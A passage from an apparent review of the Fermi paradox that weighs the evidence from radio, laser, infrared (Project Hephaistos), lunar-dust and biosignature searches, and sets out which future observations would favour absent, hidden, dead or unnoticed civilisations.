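| OVRO-LWA | All-sky images, at 33 light years | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 6 |
| OVRO-LWA | All-sky images, at 3,260 light years | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 60,000 |
| Very Large Array | About 208,000 stars within 326 light years | 8 × 10¹⁷, if the signal fills the band | 40,000 |

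Broad signals are harder to recognise because stars also emit radio waves, especially when they flare. Croft found 51 stars that coincided with a radio source, and 50 of them are flare stars, close binaries or other natural emitters. The other, a red dwarf called LSPM J1943+5337, had moved 1.1 arcseconds away from its source by 2024 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The source is probably a distant galaxy, though Croft does not consider the matter settled.

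The result also depends on which stars count. Among stars broadly like the Sun, Croft would have had seven steady detections, against 1.6 expected by chance. Most of the unexplained detections were at stars that showed signs of a companion, whose flares could produce the radio emission. Croft therefore stopped counting weaker signals from such stars, which left one steady detection against 1.3 expected. The rule is reasonable because close binaries dominate the known radio stars, but Croft adopted it after seeing the excess.

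Zuckerman argued in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) that astronomers could not have overlooked a strong broad signal from an old Sun-like star, because no radio survey has detected any such star. In Croft's figures, the typical detection limit is 400 million watts per hertz of bandwidth, and the Earth leaks about 400. A civilisation that used a thousand times as much power as we do, and leaked in proportion, would still be a thousand times too faint to detect.

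A laser needs far less power than a radio transmitter, because a telescope can focus light into a much narrower beam than a radio dish of the same size can. In 2017 Nathaniel Tellis and Geoffrey Marcy reported finding no laser light in the spectra of 5,600 nearby stars. They could have detected lasers of 3 kilowatts to 13 megawatts, depending on the star and the colour, if the senders had aimed them at us through a ten-metre telescope.

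The best-known unexplained signal is the Wow! signal, which a telescope at Ohio State University recorded for 72 seconds on 15 August 1977. Williams (2026), in *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part IX*, reports that the same observatory looked for it again over the next 22 years without success. According to a 2024 proposal, the signal came from a cold hydrogen cloud that brightened suddenly because of radiation from a star. Nobody has proved this, but a single burst with no message in it is very weak evidence of a civilisation. The signal also shows how easily a brief search could miss a transmitter that is usually silent.

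### The fraction of possible signals examined

In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) estimated how much of the "cosmic haystack" of possible radio signals astronomers had examined. Their haystack contains signals from transmitters of at least 10¹³ watts within about 33,000 light years, at frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz. The signals can be up to 20 megahertz wide and may repeat as rarely as once a year.

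The main radio surveys together covered a fraction of 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the search space. That is like examining about 8,000 litres of the Earth's oceans, roughly a small swimming pool.

An early Breakthrough Listen survey of 692 stars shows why the number is so small. It covered 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the haystack, which is approximately the product of these five fractions:

| What limited the survey | Fraction covered |
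|---|---|
| It covered 10.6 square degrees of sky | 1 in 3,900 |
| It covered frequencies from 1.1 to 1.9 gigahertz | 1 in 140 |
| It counted five minutes per star, but a signal might come once a year | 1 in 105,000 |
| It could detect only the strongest transmitters at great distances | 1 in 33,000 |
| It was less sensitive to wide signals than to narrow ones | 1 in 1,400 |

The last three fractions depend heavily on where Wright and colleagues drew the boundaries. If we count only narrow, continuous signals from within 326 light years, the third and fifth limits disappear, and the fourth shrinks to about one in three. The same survey then covers about one part in two million, more than a trillion times as much as before. Assuming that transmitters exist only near stars would raise the figure again, because most of the sky between the stars would no longer count.

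An earlier estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues was just as sensitive to its assumptions. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives their range as 5 × 10⁻²⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, depending on whether a transmitter lasts 100 years or three billion. In the ocean comparison, that is between a drop and 2,100 litres.

*Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) criticizes the haystack measure for ignoring how likely each kind of signal is, so much of the unsearched volume may represent signals nobody would ever send. The measure also gives most of its weight to high frequencies. It is useful for comparing surveys, but a searched fraction of 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ does not mean that we had only that chance of finding someone.

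Newer work has added little to the fraction searched. The full Allen Telescope Array survey would cover at most 3.1 × 10⁻²⁰ of the haystack, increasing the 2018 total by about half a percent.

### Waste heat from galaxies and stars

Searches for waste heat could detect a civilisation that sends no signals, because almost all the energy a civilisation uses eventually becomes heat. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues published an infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies. According to Wright and colleagues, none contained a civilisation that used more than 85 percent of its galaxy's starlight. If one in 33,000 galaxies like these had contained such a civilisation, the survey would have had only about a 5 percent chance of finding none. But a civilisation that used half its galaxy's light could have escaped notice.

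Searches around single stars can detect much smaller projects. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) looked for heat from Dyson swarms that collect only part of a star's light. They picked out seven candidates, all red dwarfs, from about five million stars within 980 light years. Each seemed to give off too much infrared light, as if a swarm were intercepting 7 to 17 percent of the star's output.

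Dust around a young star can look much the same. In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the seven stars have normal masses, sizes and surface gravities for mature red dwarfs. Their spectra of some candidates also showed no sign of youth. These findings made ordinary young dust discs an unlikely explanation, but the heat could still have come from something behind the stars.

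WISE, the infrared satellite that supplied the data, blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at one of the two relevant wavelengths and 12 at the other. A dusty galaxy behind a star could therefore be mistaken for a swarm around it. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources near candidates A, B and G. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) used sharper observations to trace the source near G to a galaxy with an active black hole.

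The James Webb Space Telescope then observed D and E in 2025. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) reported a second object about one arcsecond from each star, and the spectra show that both objects are distant galaxies. At 15 micrometres, D's star supplies only about 2 percent of the combined light of star and galaxy. The objects cannot be swarms, because a swarm at the inferred temperature would lie closer to its star than the Earth is to the Sun, and Webb could not have separated the two.

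Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the other stars against older images and radio surveys. With the Webb results, the seven now stand as follows:

| Candidate | Distance (light years) | Starlight a swarm would intercept | Current explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 8% | Probably an active galaxy almost exactly behind the star |
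| B | 690 | 7% | Strong evidence for a galaxy about 3 arcseconds away |
| C | 720 | 14% | Strong evidence for a galaxy 3.5 arcseconds away |
| D | 690 | 16% | Galaxy, confirmed by Webb |
| E | 900 | 8% | Galaxy, confirmed by Webb |
| F | 860 | 17% | Open, with no galaxy found so far |
| G | 820 | 13% | Galaxy, confirmed by radio imaging |

F remains unexplained, and nobody has yet observed it with Webb. It is not a promising exception, because Ren and colleagues had also found no clear evidence of a galaxy behind D or E, and Webb observations later revealed one behind each. Three further stars with weaker infrared measurements, H, I and J, also remain unexplained, although H and J have faint objects nearby that might be responsible.

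Seven stars could plausibly line up this closely with dusty galaxies by chance. Among all five million stars, we would expect about six to have an infrared-bright galaxy within one arcsecond, and sixty within 3.25. Suazo and colleagues thought such alignments unlikely because they calculated the odds for only the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both wavelengths. But as Zackrisson and colleagues point out, a star may have been on that list only because a galaxy behind it supplied the infrared light.

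Those figures are too high, because the selection process would have rejected many of the galaxies for being visible at other wavelengths. Explaining all seven candidates requires at least 0.5 suitable galaxies per square degree. Surveys have counted only about 0.03 per square degree of the most likely type, but the galaxies they counted were brighter than most of those needed to explain the candidates, and fainter galaxies are more numerous. Background galaxies could therefore plausibly account for every candidate.

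### Why old swarms may have vanished

Dyson swarms once seemed a good way to find dead civilisations, because something that large might outlast its builders by billions of years. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, argues that most would not. No known material could support a solid shell around a star, so a swarm would consist of a vast number of separate objects in orbit. If nobody steers them and their orbits are random, a typical object hits another after about

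t = P / (2πF)

where P is the time it takes to orbit the star and F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm intercepts. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, this is about two months. Each collision can also produce hundreds of fragments, which go on to destroy other objects. Allowing for these, Lacki finds that the swarm could become dust in about two days. Around a small red dwarf, where the objects orbit closer in and faster, it could take ten minutes.

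Sparse swarms last longer. About 340 Earth-sized screens would be enough for observers in every direction to see one pass in front of the star. Lacki estimates that such a swarm would survive for about 41,000 years.

Sensible builders would put the objects in a swarm on orbits that don't cross, and could keep them there as long as someone corrected their courses. Once the corrections stopped, the gravity of planets or a companion star could make the orbits cross within millions of years, and the pressure of starlight would also disturb them. In *Dust to Dust* (2026), Lacki adds that an abandoned swarm without self-repair or working engines cannot prevent this.

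Abandoned swarms would be rare if they lasted only a few million years. Suppose 10,000 civilisations had each built a swarm at some point in the Galaxy's ten-billion-year history, and each swarm lasted ten million years after its builders died. On average, only ten abandoned swarms would exist now, among a hundred billion stars. A search of five million stars would almost certainly miss them all.

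Infrared surveys therefore mainly limit the number of swarms that someone or some machine still maintains. Lacki's result also makes more plausible Haqq-Misra and Baum's suggestion that a civilisation might have filled the Galaxy and then collapsed, because its largest ruins may no longer be visible.

### Artefacts and claims of visitors

A search of the Solar System could in principle find something that arrived billions of years ago. But *The Search for Technosignatures* concludes that humans have barely begun to look systematically for probes or traces of past visits. Even objects ten metres across, the upper end of Haqq-Misra and Baum's size estimate, could have escaped notice.

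The Earth preserves little evidence of brief visits because erosion and the movement of the continents destroy most traces. The same review cites an estimate that we would be unlikely to find artefacts more than four million years old. Four million years is less than a thousandth of the planet's history, so if visitors had come a thousand times at random dates, we would expect only about one visit to fall within that period.

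Wright and colleagues make a similar point against Hart. Humans can cross the Earth in days, yet most places on its surface show no obvious sign of us. Clearly, no aliens have taken over the Earth, but it is much less clear that there are no alien machines in the Solar System today.

Some people believe we have already seen such machines, in the form of unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the current name for UFOs. Crawford doubts this for three reasons. Nothing logically connects an unexplained sighting with extraterrestrials, nobody has produced persuasive evidence of a connection, and visitors here today would imply a heavily populated Galaxy, for which there is no other evidence. The third reason is weaker, because a single civilisation with self-replicating probes could have reached every star. The first two are enough to reject UAP as an answer to Fermi's question unless better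 evidence appears. Crawford still thinks scientists should study UAP.

Objects from other stars are easier to test because astronomers can predict their positions. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) describes using China's largest radio telescope to search for transmissions from an interstellar comet. Nobody has confirmed an artificial signal from the comet.

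The paper also gives a method for judging how much such a silence should change our minds. The chance of detecting a transmitter depends on its strength and on the share of plausible frequencies that the telescope covers. Suppose we start with a one in 1,000 chance that a comet carries a transmitter. If we search half of the plausible frequencies and would detect 90 percent of transmitters on them, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about one in 1,800. The search could not detect a probe that never transmits.

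### Strong limits and weak ones

The evidence is strongest against civilisations that take over everything they reach. Our evolutionary history shows that none has taken over the Earth, and the survey of 100,000 galaxies shows that civilisations capturing nearly all of a galaxy's light are at most very rare. Neither result depends on guessing which frequency to listen on or on a civilisation wanting to be found.

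By contrast, searches have set only very weak limits on how common modest civilisations are. Suppose that one star in a thousand had a transmitter as strong as Arecibo's radar, permanently aimed at us on a frequency that Breakthrough Listen searched. The Galaxy would contain 100 million such transmitters, yet a search of 1,327 stars would still have a 27 percent chance of finding none.

Even in Crawford's example of 1,000 living civilisations, only one star in a hundred million has one. Astronomers would have to search about 75,000 times as many stars as Breakthrough Listen did to expect to find one, and that civilisation would have to be transmitting towards us. Radio searches put no limit on the number of civilisations that transmit nothing.

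## Observations that could tell absent, hidden and dead civilisations apart

Every answer to Fermi's question predicts that most searches for signals will fail, so another failed search does little to tell them apart. They differ in what else we should find. If life hardly ever starts, the planets near us should be lifeless. If the hard step comes later, many planets should have life, but hardly any should ever have had technology. If civilisations are hiding, whether by agreement or out of fear, there should be many old planets rich in life, and perhaps some waste they failed to remove. If civilisations destroy themselves, a few planets should still show the damage. If civilisations are only small or faint, better telescopes should eventually find a living one.

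### What self-destruction would look like from far away

Stevens and colleagues considered ways humans could end their own civilisation and estimated what an astronomer in another planetary system could see.

| Hazard | Trace | How long it lasts | Could we see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Flash of gamma rays | Milliseconds | Not from another star, with arsenals like ours |
| Nuclear war | Glowing air, lost ozone, dust | Up to about 5 years | Perhaps, with better instruments |
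| Disease that kills one species | Gases from decay | Under a year | Only by great luck |
| Disease that kills all animals | Gases from decay | About 30 years | Perhaps |
| Runaway nanotechnology | Deserts of artificial sand | Several thousand years | Perhaps |
| Industrial pollution | Gases such as CFCs | 10 to 100,000 years | Perhaps, at ten times the Earth's level |
| Nuclear waste dumped in a star | Rare elements in the starlight | Over 100,000 years | Mainly in stars heavier than the Sun |
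| Debris in orbit | A ring around the planet | Under 100,000 years | Not yet |
| Destruction of the planet | A flash, then a disc of dust | Days for the flash, centuries or more for the dust | Yes, but it would look natural |

The gamma-ray flash from a nuclear war would be faint. Stevens and colleagues compared it with a gamma-ray burst, a flash from a collapsing or colliding star, that went off about 130 million light years away. Detonating the Earth's whole arsenal would look as bright as that burst only from within about eight times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is closer than Saturn. To look as bright from the nearest star, the explosions would have to be about a billion times stronger, releasing about as much energy as the Sun does in a minute. From 100 light years away, they would have to be about 600 billion times stronger.

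Damage to the atmosphere would be visible for longer. Radioactive fallout would ionise the upper air and could make a green line emitted by its oxygen about ten times as bright for several years. Reflected starlight would probably make this glow too hard to detect unless astronomers knew the star's own light very precisely. Stevens and colleagues may also have overestimated the fallout because of their error about the density of explosions. The explosions would also destroy ozone and throw up dust that hid the other signs. Since an asteroid impact can fill the air with dust too, astronomers would need to observe several of these changes in quick succession, preferably on a planet they had observed before the war.

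Engineered disease is the most plausible of these hazards as an answer to Fermi's question, but it is one of the hardest to detect. Decaying bodies give off methanethiol, a gas with no known source other than life. Sunlight soon breaks it down, leaving ethane, which also lasts less than a year. If the disease killed every animal on the planet, there would be about a hundred times as much dead matter, and the gases would enter the air over about 30 years. Surviving scavengers would weaken the signal.

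Nanotechnology that consumed a quarter of the Earth's living matter would leave a vast amount of fine sand. Sand grains cast shadows, which disappear when the light comes from directly behind the observer. A planet covered in sand should therefore brighten just before it passes behind its star, as the Moon brightens by about 40 percent when it is full. Rivers and rain would take several thousand years to carry the sand into the sea.

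Some of the more lasting traces don't show whether a civilisation has died. A civilisation might drop its nuclear waste into its star, adding elements such as praseodymium that are naturally scarce there, but the waste would look the same whether its makers were alive or dead. In a star like the Sun, currents would carry most of it too deep to see. Stars above about 1.5 times the Sun's mass would keep it near the surface, but they burn out in a few billion years, less time than the Earth took to produce humans. A destroyed planet would release as much energy as the Sun does in about a week, but a natural collision between two planets can release as much.

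Industrial gases are the most useful trace, because a mixture of them can indicate when production stopped. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which humans once used widely in refrigerators and spray cans, survive in the air for ten to 100,000 years, depending on the compound. If astronomers found the long-lived ones without the short-lived ones, production must have stopped some time ago. The civilisation could have died out, or it could have cleaned up its industry, as humanity has largely done with CFCs. Stevens and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that the James Webb Space Telescope could detect CFCs on an Earth-like planet at ten times the level in Earth's atmosphere.

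All these traces are brief compared with the age of the Galaxy. Suppose that one civilisation arises each year, as in Crawford's most generous case, and that each destroys itself and leaves industrial gases for 100,000 years. The Galaxy would then contain 100,000 polluted planets at any time, or one for every million stars. A check of 20 planets around nearby stars would have about a one in 50,000 chance of including one. If each civilisation instead left only the traces of a nuclear war, which last five years, the Galaxy would contain five such planets at any time. Finding no ruined planets is therefore no evidence against self-destruction, but finding even one in a small sample would suggest that they are far more common than this.

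### Brief and bright, or faint and lasting

The most common kind of civilisation may not be the kind we find first. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, argues that the first one we detect will probably be unusually "loud", and perhaps in its final phase. Astronomy has many precedents. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, although giants make up less than 1 percent of all stars. Seven of the first 22 planets confirmed around other stars were large planets in very tight orbits, which fewer than 1 percent of Sun-like stars have.

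To find when loud civilisations would dominate, let η be the fraction of all civilisations that are loud at a given moment, and let L₊ and L₋ be the luminosities of a loud and a quiet one. The distance at which we can detect a source grows with the square root of its luminosity, and the volume of space within that distance grows with the cube of the distance. The number we can detect is therefore proportional to how common they are, multiplied by L^(3/2). For loud and quiet civilisations, the ratio of these numbers is

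N₊/N₋ = [η / (1 − η)] × (L₊/L₋)^(3/2)

When η is small, this is almost exactly η(L₊/L₋)^(3/2). If that value is greater than one, we should expect to find a loud civilisation first. If one civilisation in a million is loud at any moment, this requires the loud ones to be more than 10,000 times as luminous as the rest. At 10,000 times the luminosity, we could see them from 100 times as far away, and so in a million times the volume, which makes up for their rarity.

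Such brightness takes energy. Suppose that a fraction f of civilisations ever become loud, and that each stays loud for a fraction t of its life and releases a fraction α of its lifetime energy in that phase. It is then about α/t times as luminous as a quiet one, and since η is f × t, the condition becomes

fα^(3/2) / √t > 1

If every civilisation is loud for a millionth of its life, or about four days in 10,000 years, it must release more than 1 percent of its lifetime energy in those four days. If only one in a thousand ever becomes loud, each loud civilisation would have to release all of its lifetime energy in that time.

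Kipping mentions global nuclear war as the brightest event humanity could produce, but it falls far short of this condition. The world's arsenals hold about two weeks' worth of humanity's present energy use, or roughly four millionths of what we would use in 10,000 years at today's rate. A four-day war would have to release about 2,400 times the energy in those arsenals to meet the condition.

The condition is easier to meet for astronomers who keep watching, because Kipping's calculation counts only what is visible at one moment. A survey that watched the whole sky for ten years would catch about a thousand times as many four-day episodes, and the required luminosity ratio would fall from 10,000 to 100. This strengthens Kipping's case for wide surveys that look for any strange change in the sky, such as the Vera C. Rubin Observatory's. Confirming a discovery would be harder because, as with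 the Wow! signal, nobody could observe the event again.

Balbi and Ćirković reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*. They simulated a million technosignatures within 1,000 light years that began at random times in the Galaxy's history, with every order of magnitude of duration up to a billion years equally common. Nearly all of those whose light is reaching us now lasted at least about a million years, and their median age was over 100 million years. This is because, in a Galaxy ten billion years old, a trace that lasts a thousand years has a one in ten million chance of being visible today, while one that lasts a billion years has a one in ten chance.

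If traces last a thousand years each, about ten million must have existed within 1,000 light years for us to expect one to be visible now. That is roughly one for every star system in that region. Ten would be enough if each lasted a billion years.

Kipping compares luminosities and leaves out very long-lived traces, while Balbi and Ćirković ignore signal strength. Together, their arguments imply that the number of traces we can see is proportional to D × L^(3/2), where D is how long each trace lasts and L is its luminosity. A thousand-year trace is as easy to find as a billion-year one if it is 10,000 times as bright.

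Whether brief or long-lasting traces are easier to find depends on what keeps them visible. A transmitter that uses a fixed store of energy E over a time D has a luminosity of E/D. Its chance of discovery is proportional to E^(3/2)/√D, so shorter bursts are more likely to be found. Gases, debris and abandoned objects need no power supply, so the longest-lasting ones are the most likely to be found.

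The first civilisation discovered would be a poor guide to the typical one. Finding a loud civilisation in its last days would not show that most end like that. An object a hundred million years old would not show that civilisations live long either, because, as Balbi and Ćirković point out, its makers may be extinct.

### Dust that a quarantine might not stop

Hidden civilisations might be unable to stop their dust from escaping, so Crawford proposes searching lunar soil for specks of unusual alloys that have drifted from other stars. The idea comes from Alexey Arkhipov of the Radio Astronomy Institute in Kharkiv, Ukraine. According to *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019), Arkhipov estimated that between 3 and 15 percent of space debris ends up in interstellar space.

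In *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026) worked out what such a search could show. Stars slightly brighter than the Sun can push grains about 0.3 micrometres in radius out of their systems. Interstellar gas then slows the grains and carries them along, perhaps for 3,000 light years, before they wear away after 100 million to a billion years. Most grains reaching the Moon would hit it so fast that they melted or vaporised. But the pressure of sunlight slows some of them, and between one in 5,000 and one in 300 would land at less than 5 kilometres per second. Some of these might survive in recognisable form. Small impacts would then mix them into the top metre of soil, which holds about four billion years of deposits.

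If lunar soil contains an average of three recognisable grains of artificial dust per cubic metre, the chance of finding none in a given cubic metre is e⁻³, or 5 percent. On this basis, Pinault and colleagues calculate that finding none in a cubic metre would rule out Sun-like systems having each ejected, on average, more than a tenth of the Earth's mass in such dust over ten billion years.

In Crawford's generous case, about one star in ten has had a civilisation, so each civilisation would have to scatter an Earth's mass of dust. Humanity sends about 100 kilograms a year out of the Solar System. A billion years at that rate would total 10¹¹ kilograms, about thirteen orders of magnitude below the limit for a single star. Even a search that sifted the top metre of the entire Moon and missed nothing would only just detect ten billion civilisations that each shed 10¹¹ kilograms, assuming it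 all became dust of the right size.

The test is much better at finding the remains of giant structures. Abandoned Dyson swarms may last only a few thousand years, in which case infrared surveys cannot rule out that nearly every star once had one. Finding no remains in a cubic metre of soil could rule this out for swarms as massive as planets, but it could not rule out the lightest possible swarms, or events so rare that the Sun never passed through their dust. If the dust stays within about 330 light years of its source, the Sun would miss it when fewer than about one Sun-like star in 10,000 has released any.

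Visitors would leave far more evidence for the same mass. If they had spread particles a micrometre in radius evenly over the Moon, and the soil had retained them, about 1.4 kilograms of them would be enough for a cubic metre of soil to contain some.

Nobody can do this search properly yet. The Apollo missions brought back 382 kilograms of material, perhaps a third of a cubic metre of soil, and no present laboratory could examine every grain in a cubic metre. Researchers would also have to rule out rare natural minerals and fragments of our own spacecraft. Some artificial grains would look natural after the impact, so finding none in a sample would limit only the amount of artificial material that we could recognise.

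One confirmed artificial grain would prove that another civilisation had existed, but it would not show whether that civilisation was hiding or dead, since the grain could have lain in the soil for billions of years.

### Living worlds without technology

The living planets where civilisations evolve would also be hard to hide. Crawford notes that a planet like the Earth could produce technological species many times, perhaps dozens, in the billion or more years after complex life appeared. If astronomers found many planets with rich biospheres but no trace of technology, that might be a hint that somebody is concealing it.

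A Great Filter between complex life and technology predicts the same observation. If animals almost never evolve into toolmakers, the Galaxy could have many planets with complex life but no technology. Both explanations make the absence of technology practically certain, so this observation cannot change the odds between them. It would only count against explanations that place the filter earlier, at the origin of life or of complex cells. Crawford accepts this, and thinks we may eventually have to send interstellar probes to find out.

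Short lifetimes could also explain a failure to find technology on planets with rich biospheres. Suppose such a planet produces 24 civilisations in a billion years, each detectable for 1,000 years. Its technology would be visible for only 24,000 of those billion years, so we would have to look at about 42,000 such planets to expect one example. Finding none on the few dozen planets that telescopes might examine in the coming decades would be unsurprising, even if civilisations had evolved and did not hide.

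### What a survey of nearby planets could show

The view that civilisations are absent because life rarely starts is the easiest to test with telescopes. If a share η of suitable planets has detectable life, the chance that N planets all lack it is (1 − η)^N. If η is 20 percent, all 40 planets in a survey would lack detectable life only about once in 7,500 surveys. *What if we find nothing?* (Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that 40 clear negative results would put the share below about 20 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, and that 80 would put it below 10 percent.

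They applied this to two space telescopes still being planned. NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory, which the agency has aimed to launch in the 2040s, would photograph planets around nearby stars. The Large Interferometer for Exoplanets (LIFE), a European-led proposal with no approved launch date, would study the planets' heat. The last column gives the highest share of planets that could have the feature if no surveyed planet did.

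| Survey | Expected planets | Upper limit after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| LIFE, 2-metre mirrors | 6 | 57% |
| LIFE, 3.5-metre mirrors | 16 | 28% |
| Habitable Worlds Observatory, looking for oxygen | 17 | 26% |
| Habitable Worlds Observatory, looking for water | 20 | 23% |
| LIFE, 3.5-metre mirrors and a wider range of orbits | 38 | 13% |

The Extremely Large Telescope in Chile, which should begin observing around 2030, could help sooner. With an advanced planet-imaging instrument, it might check up to 19 planets around small nearby stars for oxygen in a ten-year survey.

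These limits are far too weak to prove that life is rare enough to explain the silence. If the Galaxy has ten billion suitable planets and 10 percent of them have life, that is still a billion planets. But an empty survey would be stronger evidence if, as Kipping and Lewis argue, life should arise on nearly all suitable planets or hardly any. If 90 percent of suitable planets had detectable life, the chance of finding none on 20 of them would be one in 10²⁰, so a negative result would leave "hardly any" as the only option.

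Mistakes in reading individual planets matter more than the size of the survey. If astronomers wrongly declare 20 percent of the planets they observe lifeless, the upper limit on the share of planets with life can never fall below 40 percent, however many they observe. Wrongly declaring 5 percent lifeless does more harm than finding that half of the planets surveyed are the wrong type. A survey that looks for oxygen would also miss life on any planet like the young Earth, which had life but almost no oxygen.

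False alarms are possible too. In 2025 astronomers using the Webb telescope reported signs of dimethyl sulfide on the planet K2-18b. Plankton make nearly all of this gas on Earth, but *The Search for Technosignatures* calls the case for life highly speculative, because the gas may also form without it.

A convincing detection would be much more informative than an empty survey. Independent life on even one of 20 planets, like independent life on Mars, would make it very hard to believe that life almost never starts. Astronomers would still have to check whether it had started independently. Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, consider the possibility that life spreads between neighbouring planetary systems, in which case living planets might cluster around us and be weaker evidence about the rest of the Galaxy.

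### Which observations favour which answers

In the table, "untouched" means the observation would leave an answer about as plausible as before. "Hidden" covers both the zoo and the dark forest, because none of these tests can distinguish between them.

| Observation | Absent | Hidden | Dead | Present but unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another failed search for radio signals | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
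| No life on 80 nearby planets | Favours | Slightly against | Slightly against | Slightly against |
| Independent life on a nearby planet | Against, unless a later step is hard | Slightly favours | Slightly favours | Slightly favours |
| Dozens of planets rich in life, none with technology | Favours a hard step after complex life | Favours | Favours | Slightly favours |
| Long-lived industrial gases without short-lived ones | Against | Against | Favours | Slightly favours, if industry became cleaner |
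| A brief, bright flash that is clearly artificial | Against | Against | Slightly favours | Slightly favours |
| An artificial grain in lunar soil | Against | Favours | Favours | Favours |
| No artificial grains in a cubic metre of lunar soil | Untouched | Untouched, unless they build on a planetary scale | Untouched, unless they built on a planetary scale | Untouched, unless they build on a planetary scale |
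| A steady artificial signal from a nearby star | Against | Against | Against, unless the transmitter outlived its makers | Favours |
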